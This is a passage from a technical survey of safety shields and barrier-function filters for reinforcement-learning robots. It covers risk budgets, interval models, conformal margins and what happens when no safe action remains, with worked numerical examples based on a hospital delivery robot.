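Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on two simulated robots, Point and Car, in four Safety Gymnasium tasks. They combined it with a training penalty that steers the policy away from actions with high long-term cost. They compared the result with six existing safe-learning methods, which received the true hidden parameters. The existing methods still had trouble when the parameters varied between episodes. With the Point robot, their total cost during training was 38.41, compared with 18.0 when the parameters stayed fixed.

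The table shows the percentage of time steps with a violation near the end of training for two of those methods, RCPO and PPO-Lag, which both adjust the penalty for violations as they learn. The ranges cover shields that sampled 5, 10, 20 or 50 actions.

| Task | RCPO | RCPO with penalty and shield | PPO-Lag | PPO-Lag with penalty and shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 2.50 | 1.96–2.34 | 3.35 | 2.60–2.86 |
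| Point, button | 1.69 | 1.58–2.43 | 2.94 | 2.67–3.12 |
| Point, push | 0.63 | 0.51–0.90 | 1.15 | 0.82–1.27 |
| Point, circle | 2.47 | 1.38–2.16 | 13.38 | 2.03–4.25 |
| Car, goal | 2.23 | 1.84–2.65 | 3.36 | 3.43–3.79 |
| Car, button | 1.89 | 1.52–1.99 | 3.58 | 2.64–3.35 |
| Car, push | 0.60 | 0.50–0.86 | 1.14 | 1.01–1.48 |
| Car, circle | 1.58 | 1.28–1.88 | 2.57 | 0.93–1.49 |

These gains are smaller and less regular than the paper's summary of consistently lower rates suggests. In 13 of the 32 combinations with RCPO, the shielded agent violated the constraint more often than plain RCPO. With 50 samples, the shielded agent did better in seven of the eight tasks, but each figure averages only three training runs and the differences are often within the spread. The shield contributed little to the largest improvement, from 13.38% to between 2.03% and 4.25%, since the training penalty alone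 lowered the rate to 2.15%. Kwon and colleagues found no consistent benefit from sampling more actions, which they attribute to large prediction errors that can give a dangerous action a high score.

Several rates are above the 2% that the theorem allows when at least one action passes at every step. If the margins worked as intended, a rate of 3.5% would mean that no action passed on at least 1.5% of steps. The paper reports that the initial distance check triggered a full test on 7% to 29% of steps, but a full test can still find an action that passes.

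For the out-of-distribution tests, Kwon and colleagues moved the hidden parameters outside the training range. During training, each was between 0.3 and 1.7 times its normal value. In the tests, most were between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5 times normal, and three of the tasks had two extra hazards. The results appear only as a plot of reward against violation rate. The combination of penalty and shield had high reward and few violations in all tasks. Two baselines, CPO and Saute, also kept violations low but earned less reward, and the others varied widely. All the tests were in simulation, and Kwon and colleagues warn against false confidence where the training data cover extreme conditions poorly.

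### Wider margins after a surprise

A margin can also follow the latest prediction error, without a target miss rate. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) surrounds every unsafe state with a buffer whose width is proportional to the distance between the predicted and the actual state. In a test on a frozen lake with holes, each move suddenly began to carry the robot one tile further. The shield's model still predicted the old movement, but the buffer kept the robot further from the holes while the model learned the new one. Once the model had predicted a set number of steps correctly, the buffer disappeared. The paper reports a tenfold reduction in violations compared with a shield alone.

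The buffer appears only after the first wrong prediction, so it can't prevent an accident on that step. It may also block every route between closely spaced holes, and the published algorithm has no rule for that case. A sensible rule would be easy to add because the algorithm marks holes and buffer tiles with different values. If every move is blocked, the shield could let the robot onto a buffer tile but still keep it out of the holes.

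*AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) shows that conformal methods become very conservative in changing environments if they adjust only the size of the error region and keep its shape. For example, if a robot slides forwards on a wet floor, such a method would also widen the margins at its sides, which could leave the robot with no permitted action in a narrow corridor.

### Whether a threshold that gives way still constrains anything

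Suppose that whenever no action passes, a shield raises its threshold θ just enough to admit one. Every action the robot takes then meets the threshold in force at the time, so no action can count as a breach. When θ is raised, the rule permits the same action that a fallback without a margin would permit, but it hides the failure to meet the original requirement. If θ stays at its new value, the rule is worse than the fallback, because the robot may later take the same risk when safer actions are available. The objection that such a threshold constrains nothing is therefore correct if the only reason for loosening it is that it blocked the robot.

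A hard cap resolves part of the objection. If θ may rise from 0.05 to at most 0.08, the shield can admit an action with a risk of 0.06 but not one with a risk of 0.20. The cap is then the real requirement, and 0.05 is a preference that the shield follows when it can. The allowed set can be empty even at the cap, so the designer still needs a fallback. ADVICE has such a cap, since K never drops below 3. But ADVICE runs the original action when nothing passes, so the robot may still carry out an action with no safe neighbours.

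Another approach ties the adjustment to a long-run error rate. Under adaptive conformal prediction, the margin narrows only after correct predictions, and blocked actions don't count towards narrowing it. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the same idea to the threshold at which a safety filter takes over from the normal controller. In simulation, the adaptive threshold led to fewer violations than a fixed one, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The paper describes the guarantee as soft rather than hard.

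A long-run average can still hide a high miss rate in dangerous situations. If a robot spends 50 of 1,000 steps close to people and all 20 of its permitted misses happen there, its miss rate is 2% overall but 40% near people. An unlimited margin also counts as a correct prediction, even though every action then fails the test and the robot acts anyway. If a rule adjusts θ itself and loosens it after every safe stretch, the robot's accident rate tends to rise to the permitted level, even where it could do its job with fewer accidents.

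The designer can also leave θ unchanged and record every action that exceeds it. The robot behaves as it would under any fallback, but each exception is recorded as a failure to meet the requirement. Kwon and colleagues recommend reporting failure cases and how often the shield intervenes, to help detect when a robot is operating outside the conditions its guarantees cover. Such a record prevents accidents only if it triggers a response, such as taking the robot out of service after five exceptions in a shift. A simple count would be a poor trigger, because five exceptions with a risk of 0.06 each carry a total risk of about 27%, while five with a risk of 0.5 each carry about 97%. The record should therefore add up the risks as well as the exceptions.

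## Risk budgets that prevent an empty set during the run

A shield can add up risks before the robot acts instead of recording them afterwards. The designer sets a risk budget, the largest acceptable probability of a violation over the whole run. The shield tracks the remaining budget as part of the state and permits only actions whose risk fits within it. If the budget is large enough for the risk at the start, the shield always has an action to permit later, even in a very dangerous state.

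### Why a threshold at each state does not limit the run

A shield with a fixed threshold applies it separately in every state, so an agent that has just taken a risk may take another of the same size.

In the example from Heck and colleagues, an agent faces two optional hazards of 0.1 and an unavoidable third. With a budget of 0.2, it may accept the first hazard. If it survives, which has probability 0.9, its remaining budget is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.111. Accepting the second hazard and then facing the third would carry a risk of 0.19, which exceeds that budget. An agent that avoided the first hazard still has its full budget of 0.2, so it may accept the second. Both agents are in the same state when they make the second choice, so a shield that considers only the state cannot distinguish between them.

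Könighofer and colleagues object that such accounting penalizes harmless past risks, and their objection applies to any limit on the whole run. The designer also has to decide what counts as a run. If the robot gets a new budget of 0.05 for each delivery and uses all of it every time, it has about a 64% chance of at least one collision in 20 deliveries.

### A budget for every possible next state

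Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a budget shield for a designer who knows the transition probabilities exactly. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget to every possible next state. Write b for the current budget and b′(s′) for the budget assigned to next state s′. The choice passes if

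Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b′(s′) ≤ b, and

b′(s′) ≥ U(s′) for every next state s′.

The first condition keeps the average next budget at or below the current one. The second gives each next state a budget of at least U(s′), an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from that state. U is 1 in an unsafe state, so the current budget must cover the full probability of entering one. The agent may also choose at random between actions, in which case the first condition applies to the average over them.

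The bound U must be inductive, which means that in every safe state some action satisfies

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′) ≤ U(s).

The exact lowest risk V has this property, but it is slow to compute for large models. The usual approximation starts at horizon 0 and approaches V from below. If it stops early, it may give a risk so low that no action can achieve it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use versions of the calculation that also produce an upper bound.

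The budget covers an unlimited horizon, so the designer has to either let the run end, for instance on arrival at the ward, or include a clock in the state. Otherwise the lowest risk in the toy corridor would be 1.

In June 2026, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extended this design to models learned from samples. As with the offline shield, the result is an interval MDP, so each state and action has a set of possible transition distributions. The first condition then becomes

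the largest value of Σ P(s′) · b′(s′) over all P in the set for s and a ≤ b.

The shield computes U with the same worst case, so the average next budget can't exceed the current one under any model in the set.

### Why some choice always passes

Suppose the current budget b is at least U(s) in a safe state s. Because U is inductive, some action keeps the worst-case average of U(s′) at or below U(s), and therefore at or below b. Taking that action and giving each next state s′ a budget of U(s′) meets both conditions, so the allowed set isn't empty. The second condition also ensures that, after any permitted choice, the new budget is at least U in the state the agent reaches. The same argument then applies at every later step, so the allowed set never becomes empty if the starting budget is at least U in the starting state.

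The same conditions limit the risk of the whole run. The average budget never rises, and a robot that has collided has a budget of 1. If we treat the run as finished at the first collision, the probability of a collision by any given step can't exceed the average budget at that step, which can't exceed the starting budget.

The designer can detect an infeasible requirement before the robot moves, because U at the start is then larger than the budget. If the model and the calculation are exact, no policy can meet the requirement. If the model comes from data, the cause may again be real danger or too few samples, and the designer can compare the optimistic and robust calculations as before. In either case, the designer knows how large a budget the shield would need. If it needs 0.08 instead of 0.05, someone can decide whether to accept 0.08, collect more data or leave the robot switched off.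 Accepting 0.08 still relaxes the requirement, but a person makes that decision once, knowing the figure.

If a robot is switched on during the crowded shift change, its lowest available risk is 0.2, so no action meets a budget of 0.05. The robot still has to do something, so the designer needs a separate rule for such a start, such as setting the budget to the lowest available risk.

### Two next states and a budget of 0.05

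The robot has a budget of 0.05 and considers an action that leads to state 1 with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and otherwise to state 2. The lowest risk is 0.01 from state 1 and 0.2 from state 2. The worst case gives state 2 as much probability as the interval allows:

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.048.

This is 0.002 below the limit of 0.05, so the action passes. If the agent saves that 0.002 for state 1, it can assign 0.0125 to state 1 and 0.2 to state 2, since 0.8 × 0.0125 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.05. The table compares this with a shield that uses a fixed threshold of 0.05 and falls back on the least risky action.

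| Next state | Lowest risk | Highest risk under the fixed threshold | Highest risk under the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 (nothing passes, so fallback) | 0.20 |
| Worst-case total | 0.048 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

In state 2, the fixed threshold allows no action, while the robot with a budget arrives with a risk budget of 0.2 and may take the least risky action. Both robots then do the same thing. The shields differ in state 1, where the fixed threshold allows four times as much risk. The budget shield can allow more risk after the bad outcome (state 2) because it is stricter after the good one (state 1).

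If the interval widens to between 0.7 and 0.9, the worst-case risk becomes 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.067, and the action fails. The agent may still take it some of the time by choosing at random between it and a safer action. If waiting has a risk of 0.03, the agent may take the riskier action up to 54% of the time, which keeps the average risk at or below 0.05.

A budget limits the risk over the whole run but not in any particular encounter. A patient who meets the robot in state 2 faces a 20% chance of contact, even if such meetings are rare. The agent can make this worse by assigning large budgets to unlikely states. If an action leads to some third state with a probability of at most 0.01, giving that state a budget of 1 adds at most 0.01 to the action's risk. The shield would then permit any action in that state, including driving straight into someone.

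A more detailed requirement could prevent this. *SC2*, by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, extends the method to nested requirements, which place probability limits inside other probability limits. For example, the designer could require that, with a probability of at least 0.95, the robot stays in states from which its collision risk is at most 0.1.

### Learning the model first

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests its shield in six environments. The shield needs only the parts of the state that matter for safety. In Pacman, for example, it ignores the coins.

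| Environment | What counts as a violation | Permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | refilling a data buffer at high speed more than 50 times | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, variant | letting a randomly changing danger level exceed 20 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb grid | stepping on a bomb | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb grid, variant | failing to get medical help soon after stepping on a bomb | 0.01 |
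| Pacman | being caught by the ghost | 0.05 |
| Slippery Pacman | being caught, when 10% of moves go wrong | 0.5 |

The researchers collected between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state from a simulator, then built a shield and trained an agent behind it. They set the intervals so that, with 95% confidence, the learned set contains the true model. In one version, the designer knows which transitions are possible. In the other, the designer knows only the smallest probability any transition can have. For comparison, the researchers also built two ordinary budget shields, one from the true model and one from the observed frequencies.

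The robust shields met the safety requirement at every sample size for which the researchers could build them. With few samples, violations were well below the permitted rate and rewards were low. As samples accumulated, the intervals narrowed and rewards approached those of a shield that used the true model.

The shield built from observed frequencies often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently broke the safety requirement, for example in Pacman. This can happen because observed frequencies can understate the risk. If an action causes a collision 5% of the time, ten samples have about a 60% chance of containing no collisions. The estimated risk is then zero, so even a correct budget rule deducts nothing for the action, and the agent can repeat it without using up its budget.

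In slippery Pacman, the robust method produced no shield from the smallest samples because the intervals were so wide that the worst-case risk at the start exceeded even a budget of 0.5. For example, if a model has 5,000 possible transitions and the 5% error probability is divided equally among them, a collision that never occurs in ten samples could still have a probability as high as 0.70. After 20,000 samples without a collision, this limit falls to about 0.0006. If each of 100 steps could end in such a collision, the worst-case total would be about 0.06, which still exceeds a budget of 0.05.

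This much data is easy to collect in a simulator but very hard to collect in a hospital. The colour bomb grid has 225 positions and five actions, so taking 20,000 samples of each combination requires 22.5 million moves. Brorholt and colleagues' loop avoids collecting so much unshielded data first, but gives up the guarantee during learning.

The measured safety rates are rough because each evaluation used 15 episodes, so a single violation changes the rate by almost seven percentage points. Averaging over training and three runs helps, but there are still too few episodes to confirm a limit of 1%. In the environment with that limit, the case for safety depends on the proof and the learned intervals.

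The paper also limits how much reward the learned shield can cost, but this bound is weak in practice. One of its terms is

ηH / (κ + ηH),

where η is the largest error of the learned model at any step, H is an upper limit on the expected length of a run, and κ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the requirement. (This κ is unrelated to the fallback margin.) With η = 0.002, H = 100 and κ = 0.01, the term is about 0.95. The theorem would then allow the agent to lose 95% of the largest possible difference in total reward. The bound does approach zero as the model improves, and the experiments show that rewards recover long before it becomes useful.

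### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Ideally, a shield would make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. A classical shield that tolerates no risk does both, but Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small MDP in which no shield can do both.

Suppose a lift takes the robot to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. On each floor, the robot can take a slow route with no risk or a shortcut with a collision risk of 0.1. The risk limit for the run is 0.05. A policy that takes the shortcut only on floor 1, or only on floor 2, has a total risk of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and is safe. A policy that takes it on both floors has a total risk of 0.1 and is unsafe.

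Suppose the robot arrives on floor 1 and tries to take the short cut. If the shield blocks the move, it interferes with the first safe policy. If it permits the move, it must block the short cut on floor 2 to keep the total within the limit, which interferes with the second. The shield can't tell which policy the robot is following, because it observes only one floor in each run. This example is essentially the whole proof, though the paper's version uses actions that are certain to fail and a limit of 0.5.

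*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* seems to contradict this when it claims that its shield is safe and still admits every safe policy. The two results are compatible because a budget shield gets more information from the agent, which must divide its budget before the lift moves. An agent that wants the short cut on floor 1 assigns 0.1 to floor 1 and nothing to floor 2, and an agent with the opposite plan does the reverse. The shields in the theorem of Heck and colleagues are not told of any such division.

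The program used in the experiments adds the same spare amount to the minimum for every next state, up to a budget of 1, so the agent can't choose how to divide the budget. In the lift example, both floors would get 0.05, so the robot could take the short cut on each floor only half the time. If the agent proposes a random choice that doesn't fit the budget, the program replaces it with a safe one computed in advance. This replacement always fits, unlike the fallback actions of a fixed-threshold shield.

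### Shields that give up part of the guarantee

Heck and colleagues propose several ways to live with the impossibility. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the run didn't go. (It uses one exact model, unlike the optimistic shields discussed earlier, which choose the most favourable of several.) It adds up the extra risk along the path so far, with each amount weighted by the probability of getting there:

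extra risk = Σ (probability of reaching the step) × (risk of the choice − lowest risk).

The agent may choose freely as long as this sum is at most the limit minus the lowest risk at the start. In the lift example, the shortcut adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 on either floor, so the shield permits it on both. The shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it allows the unsafe policy with a risk of 0.1. It guarantees only that the choices along any one path could belong to some safe policy.

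The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else. It blocks the short cut on each floor because the robot might also take the short cut on the other floor. Every policy that follows this shield is safe, but in the experiments the shield was no more permissive than a classical one.

Heck and colleagues describe shields between these two, which they call saturated. A saturated shield is safe, but would become unsafe if it permitted any further policy. One saturated shield permits the short cut only on floor 1, another only on floor 2, and others permit it with a limited probability on each floor. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but which one is best depends on where the designer wants the agent to have freedom.

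Their practical method builds towards a saturated shield from a log of recorded choices. It starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through the log in order and adds each choice if permitting it would keep the worst permitted policy within the limit. The order matters because earlier choices can use up the allowance. If a shortcut on floor 1 comes first in the log and does so, the shortcut on floor 2 stays blocked even if it would be far more useful.

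The shield can also learn during operation, but only between runs. If it updated during a run that stopped at floor 1, it would immediately permit the short cut there, because that looks safe by itself. In another run that began with the same shield, it would do the same on floor 2. Across runs, the robot would then take the short cut wherever the lift stopped, with a total risk of 0.1. If the shield updates only after a run ends, the first short cut it adds stays in the shield and rules out the second.

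### How much freedom the safe shields allow

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on a small grid with a pit, two drone delivery tasks and a power management task. They used three agents and three limits on each task, for 36 combinations. The table shows some results for an agent that pursues reward and ignores safety. Each cell gives the probability of failure and the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The fixed-margin shield permits choices whose risk is within a set amount of the lowest risk.

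| Task | Failure without shield | Limit | Classical shield | Fixed margin | Built during operation | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with pit | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0.05 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 84% | 0.050; 85% |
| Drone, small | 0.240 | 0.20 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% |
| Drone, large | 0.912 | 0.20 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% |

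The fixed-margin shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In others it permitted no more than the classical shield, and sometimes it met the limit while permitting more than the new shields, as in the last row. The designer cannot tell in advance from the shield's setting which of these will happen. The ratio rule of Jansen and colleagues did no better. Every task had a policy with no risk, so the rule blocked every risky choice.

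The shields built from a log of recorded choices always stayed within the limit, and they were usually the most permissive of the shields that did. The version built during operation was only slightly stricter, so a designer doesn't have to collect a log first. Most of the shields built from a log came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 recorded choices. Even in the slowest case, the shield handled about 700 decisions a second, which is fast enough for a hospital robot.

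These shields generalise slowly because their decisions depend on the whole path, so permission after one path doesn't carry over to another. A version without memory was often much stricter, but it sometimes permitted more in the power management task. With a random agent and a limit of 0.2, it permitted every choice, while the shield with memory permitted 84%.

### When the true model lies outside the set

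The guarantees for the shields of Heck and colleagues and for the first budget shield hold only if the model's transition probabilities are exact. The robust budget shield's guarantee requires the true probabilities to lie in its learned set. With 95% confidence intervals and a budget of 0.05, the chance of a violation is at most about 0.0975, even if a violation occurs every time the set misses the true probabilities. This bound holds only if the samples came from the environment where the robot now drives.

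If the assumption fails, the average budget can rise. In the two-state example, suppose the robot's true probability of reaching state 1 is 0.7, outside the learned interval of 0.8 to 0.9. Its average next budget is then 0.7 × 0.0125 + 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.069, and its collision risk may be that high instead of 0.05. If the true probabilities are within ε of the set at each step, the limit rises by at most hε over h steps. An error of 0.002 over 100 steps could therefore raise it from 0.05 to at most 0.25.

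A budget shield always permits some action, even when its model is wrong, because it gives every next state a budget of at least U, however likely that state really is. But this guarantee also removes a possible warning. When the robot keeps landing in dangerous states, a fixed-threshold shield may end up with an empty set, whereas a budget shield continues with the larger budget it assigned to those states.

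The problem is worse for transitions that the model rules out. They have probability zero throughout the uncertainty set, so the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the states they lead to without using any of its current budget. If one of these transitions happens, the shield may permit every action, much as the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does after the environment breaks its abstraction. A designer can avoid this by always giving states reached this way the smallest permitted budget.

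The robot's own record may still show the error. If the robot has taken the action 100 times and reached state 2 on 30 of them, a model that puts the probability at no more than 0.2 is hard to believe. The budget calculation doesn't use that record, so the designer has to test the model separately.

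## Continuous robot motion with uncertain dynamics

Most of the shields described so far choose from a short list of actions, such as driving, slowing down and waiting. A hospital robot can set its speed and steering to any value its motors allow, and its position changes continuously, so the allowed set is a range of motor commands. This range can be empty for the same reasons as a list, and the designer's method of predicting the robot's motion can be enough to make it empty.

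### A corridor that becomes too narrow on paper

Suppose the robot drives down the middle of a corridor with 0.5 metres of clearance on each side. At every step, wheel slip and an uneven floor can push it up to 0.06 metres sideways. A shield that adds up the worst possible pushes gets an error of 0.48 metres after eight steps, which is within the clearance. After nine steps the error is 0.54 metres, so the robot might touch a wall even if it aims for the exact centre. No nine-step plan passes, so the allowed set is empty.

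This calculation treats the plan as open-loop, meaning that the robot carries it out without ever correcting its position. In practice the robot measures its position and steers back. If it halves its error before each new push, the worst-case error after each step is

new error = 0.5 × old error + 0.06.

Starting from the centre, this gives errors of 0.06, 0.09, 0.105 metres and so on, never exceeding 0.12 metres. Plans of any length therefore pass with at least 0.38 metres to spare. The corridor and the pushes are the same in both calculations, so the first set was empty because of the prediction method, not because the robot was in danger. The open-loop error grows with every step, much as errors in a probability accumulate over a horizon, but steering removes part of the error at each step.

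The robot must also be able to steer hard enough. To halve an error of 0.12 metres, it has to move 0.06 metres sideways in one step. If it can move only 0.04 metres, a run of pushes in the same direction adds at least 0.02 metres per step and drives it into the wall within 24 steps, whatever the controller does. An empty set over that horizon would reflect a real limit on the robot's steering.

### Cutting a learned model into cells

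In the corridor example, the size of the pushes is known. Reed and Lahijanian (2024) assume less knowledge in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*. Their next state is f(x, a) + v, where f is an unknown function of the state and action and v is noise with a known bound. They need the bound because with unbounded noise, the probability of staying in a limited region forever is zero.

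The method estimates f with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a prediction and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near recorded data and large far from it. The method then divides the state space into cells and calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of moving from one cell to another. These bounds must account for the noise, the learning error and the differences between points in the same cell. The result is an interval MDP like the one in the offline shield.

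Their shield removes every action whose worst-case risk reaches a limit p. The risk calculation assumes the agent will later choose the most dangerous actions the shield still allows, so p limits the risk of the whole remaining run from any cell that has an action below the limit. If a cell has no such action, the shield keeps the safest one. The designer can identify these cells from the computed risk before the robot moves.

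Reed and Lahijanian call the result maximally permissive, but this can be true only if every state must meet the limit by itself. In the earlier lift example with a limit of 0.06, their shield would block the shortcut on both floors, even though a robot that takes it on only one floor has a total risk of 0.05.

They tested the method with p = 0.05. On a two-dimensional system, they simulated a million random starting points for 1,000 steps each and saw no violations with the shield. The harder test used a simulated Earth-observation satellite that had to keep its battery above 20% and its reaction wheels, which turn the satellite, below a speed limit. The model had 51,450 cells and took 17 hours to build. Smaller cells would tighten the bounds, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

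The satellite was required to stay safe for the next two one-minute steps. The shield could guarantee this in 59.6% of the cells, and in 20.4% no action could guarantee it. When Reed and Lahijanian instead required the satellite to stay safe forever, the algorithm found no safe action at all.

Yet 1,000 satellites that acted at random behind the two-step shield all survived ten orbits, while every satellite without a shield failed well before then. Although the test was finite, it covered hundreds of steps, so the shielded satellite was probably much safer than the second result suggests. Reed and Lahijanian suspect that the problem lies in the model's description of the state, which includes the speed of the wheels but not the direction of their combined spin. If they are right, more data about the same variables would not solve it.

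### Barrier functions and stopping distances

Control barrier functions avoid the division into cells. The designer chooses a function B of the state that is at least zero in the safe region and negative outside it. An input u, such as a braking force, passes if

(rate of change of B under u) + γ(B) ≥ 0,

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Far inside the safe region, B may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all. B is a control barrier function if every state has at least one input that passes. A safety filter then applies the passing input closest to the one the controller asked for. If the model is exact and the filter reacts continuously, a robot that starts in the safe region stays there.

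The definition requires that at least one input be allowed, but a designer may choose a B that doesn't meet this requirement when the motors have limits. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) reports that tight limits can leave a drone with no acceleration that satisfies every constraint. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes cases where even maximum braking would fail from cases where the robot could stop but the chosen constraint rejects every input.

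One of that paper's constraints shows the difference. For a robot at distance p from a wall, with velocity v and acceleration u away from the wall, it requires

u + 2κv + κ²p ≥ 0,

where the designer chooses κ. Suppose the robot approaches at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 0.5 metres to stop. Setting v = −1 and u = 1 gives the shortest distance at which some input passes.

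| κ | Shortest distance with a passing input | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 0.50 m |
| 2 | 0.75 m | 0.50 m |
| 4 | 0.44 m | 0.50 m |
| 8 | 0.23 m | 0.50 m |

With κ = 1, the filter rejects every input at 0.7 metres, although the robot could stop with 0.2 metres to spare. With κ = 4, it accepts full braking at 0.45 metres, when the robot can no longer avoid hitting the wall. Raising κ can therefore make the filter accept inputs again without making the robot any safer. At 0.4 metres, raising κ from 4 to 8 would let the robot accelerate towards the wall. *On the Degree of Safety* raises κ in a simulation when the filter first rejects every input, and this works only temporarily.

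### Uncertainty that grows with the input

Even a valid barrier function can leave no passing input when the robot's dynamics are uncertain. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, begin with an approximate model and use a Gaussian process to learn its error in predicting the rate of change of B. Their constraint is

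(modelled rate of change of B) + μ(x, u) − β · σ(x, u) + γ(B) ≥ 0.

Here μ is the predicted correction, σ is its standard deviation, and β sets the confidence level. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true correction is within βσ of μ for all the states and inputs considered, so an input that passes very probably satisfies the true barrier condition too.

The uncertainty σ depends on the input as well as the state. If a car has mostly accelerated, there is little data on how it brakes. Harder braking then increases both the predicted safety benefit and the uncertainty about it. Whether any input passes the safety check depends largely on which grows faster.

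Consider the constraint

−1 + u − √(0.25 + d²u²) ≥ 0.

Without braking, the predicted rate falls short by 1. Braking with force u adds u, and the square root is the allowance for uncertainty. Without that allowance, u = 1 would be enough. If d = 0.4, an input of u = 3 passes, because −1 + 3 − 1.3 = 0.7. If d = 1.1, no input passes, because for any positive u the square root is larger than 1.1u, which is more than braking adds. The allowance is this large because there is too little data about braking.

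Castañeda and colleagues generalize this comparison to any number of inputs. They write the constraint as

‖Qu + r‖ ≤ w · u + v,

where w contains the predicted effect of each input on B, Q describes how uncertainty grows with the inputs, and r and v are the parts that don't depend on u. Let λ† be the smallest eigenvalue of QᵀQ − wᵀw, with w as a row vector. If λ† is negative, the predicted benefit outgrows the uncertainty in at least one direction, and a large enough input in that direction passes. In the example λ† = d² − 1, which is −0.84 for d = 0.4 and 0.21 for d = 1.1.

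Some input may also satisfy the constraint when λ† is positive. For example, if the constraint started with +1 instead of −1, a zero input would satisfy it even with d = 1.1. Castañeda and colleagues give an exact condition that covers these cases too.

An input that is "large enough" may be more than the robot can produce. With d = 0.95, λ† is still negative, but the smallest input that passes is about 20. If the robot's brakes go up only to 5, its allowed set is empty. The feasibility result does not account for limits on the input, so a designer has to check the motor limits separately.

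The paper tests the filter on a simulated car that tries to reach 24 metres per second behind another car travelling at 14. The rear car must stay at least 1.8 seconds' driving distance behind, so B is the gap minus 1.8 times its speed. The approximate model gives the rear car half its true mass and half its true rolling resistance. With a filter that relied on this model, the car broke the distance rule after about seven seconds.

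The researchers used the data from that failed run to train the first Gaussian process. They then ran the car with the new filter until no input passed, added the new data to the training set and repeated the process. In every unfinished run, the filter ran out of allowed inputs before the car became unsafe. After seven runs and 189 data points, at least one input passed at every step, and the car drove almost as well as with an exact model.

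In these simulations, Castañeda and colleagues could stop and collect more data whenever the set of safe actions was empty. Researchers can't end the experiment that way when a real car is travelling at 20 metres per second. The first data also came from an actual safety violation.

### Testing the brakes before they are needed

A later method, from *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022), collects the missing data before the set becomes empty. A car far from any obstacle satisfies the constraint without braking, so it may reach the car in front with plenty of data about accelerating and almost none about braking.

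Their algorithm calculates λ† at every step. As long as λ† stays below a threshold just under zero, the car follows the normal filter. When λ† reaches the threshold, the car applies an input in the direction that best balances predicted safety against uncertainty, which here means braking. The algorithm updates the Gaussian process with the car's response, and λ† falls again. It also adds ordinary measurements at regular intervals.

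In a simulation that started at 20 metres per second with a gap of 100 metres and no earlier data, the extra braking kept the car at a safe distance and λ† below zero throughout. Without it, λ† became positive, and no input passed when the car got close enough to need its brakes. With good earlier data, the car never had to make a braking test.

A hospital robot could test its brakes in an empty corridor after picking up a heavy load. Unlike the adaptive shield, which explores at random, it would gather data by trying the action it may later need for safety. The tests would interrupt the journey, and sudden braking can be dangerous if someone is walking close behind.

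Castañeda and colleagues prove that the car stays in the safe region with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume that B is a valid barrier function for the real car, that λ† is negative at the start, and that the models are smooth. They also assume that the estimated effect of the inputs on B never becomes zero during the run, and that a new measurement doesn't cancel the direction that just looked safe. A designer can't fully check these last two conditions in advance. The proof relies on test inputs that may have to be large, so it doesn't cover a robot with weak brakes.

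### Letting the filter break the constraint at a price

Many filters avoid an empty set with a slack variable ξ, which measures how far the chosen input falls short of the constraint. The filter minimizes

(u − requested input)² + ρξ²,

subject to (rate of change of B) + γ(B) ≥ −ξ and ξ ≥ 0.

A large enough ξ makes any input acceptable, so the filter always has a solution. When the penalty ρ is high, the filter behaves much like a shield that falls back on the least risky action.

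A squared penalty can also cause avoidable violations. Suppose the controller requests u = 0 but the constraint needs u ≥ 1. With ρ = 10, the filter chooses u ≈ 0.91 and violates the constraint by 0.09, even though u = 1 was available. Raising ρ shrinks the violation but never removes it. A linear penalty, ρξ, would remove it in this example for any ρ of at least 2.

When the constraint includes an allowance for uncertainty, minimizing slack can favour an input with a more certain effect over one that brakes harder. In the earlier example with d = 1.1, the input that needs the least slack is about 0.99. By the model's best estimate, this is slightly less braking than the constraint requires (u = 1), while u = 3 would exceed the requirement by 2. But u = 3 needs more slack, 1.34 instead of 1.21, because its effect is less certain. A filter with little data about braking may therefore brake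 gently in an emergency. The offline shield's fallback has a similar bias towards actions with more data.

### Predictive filters that find their way back

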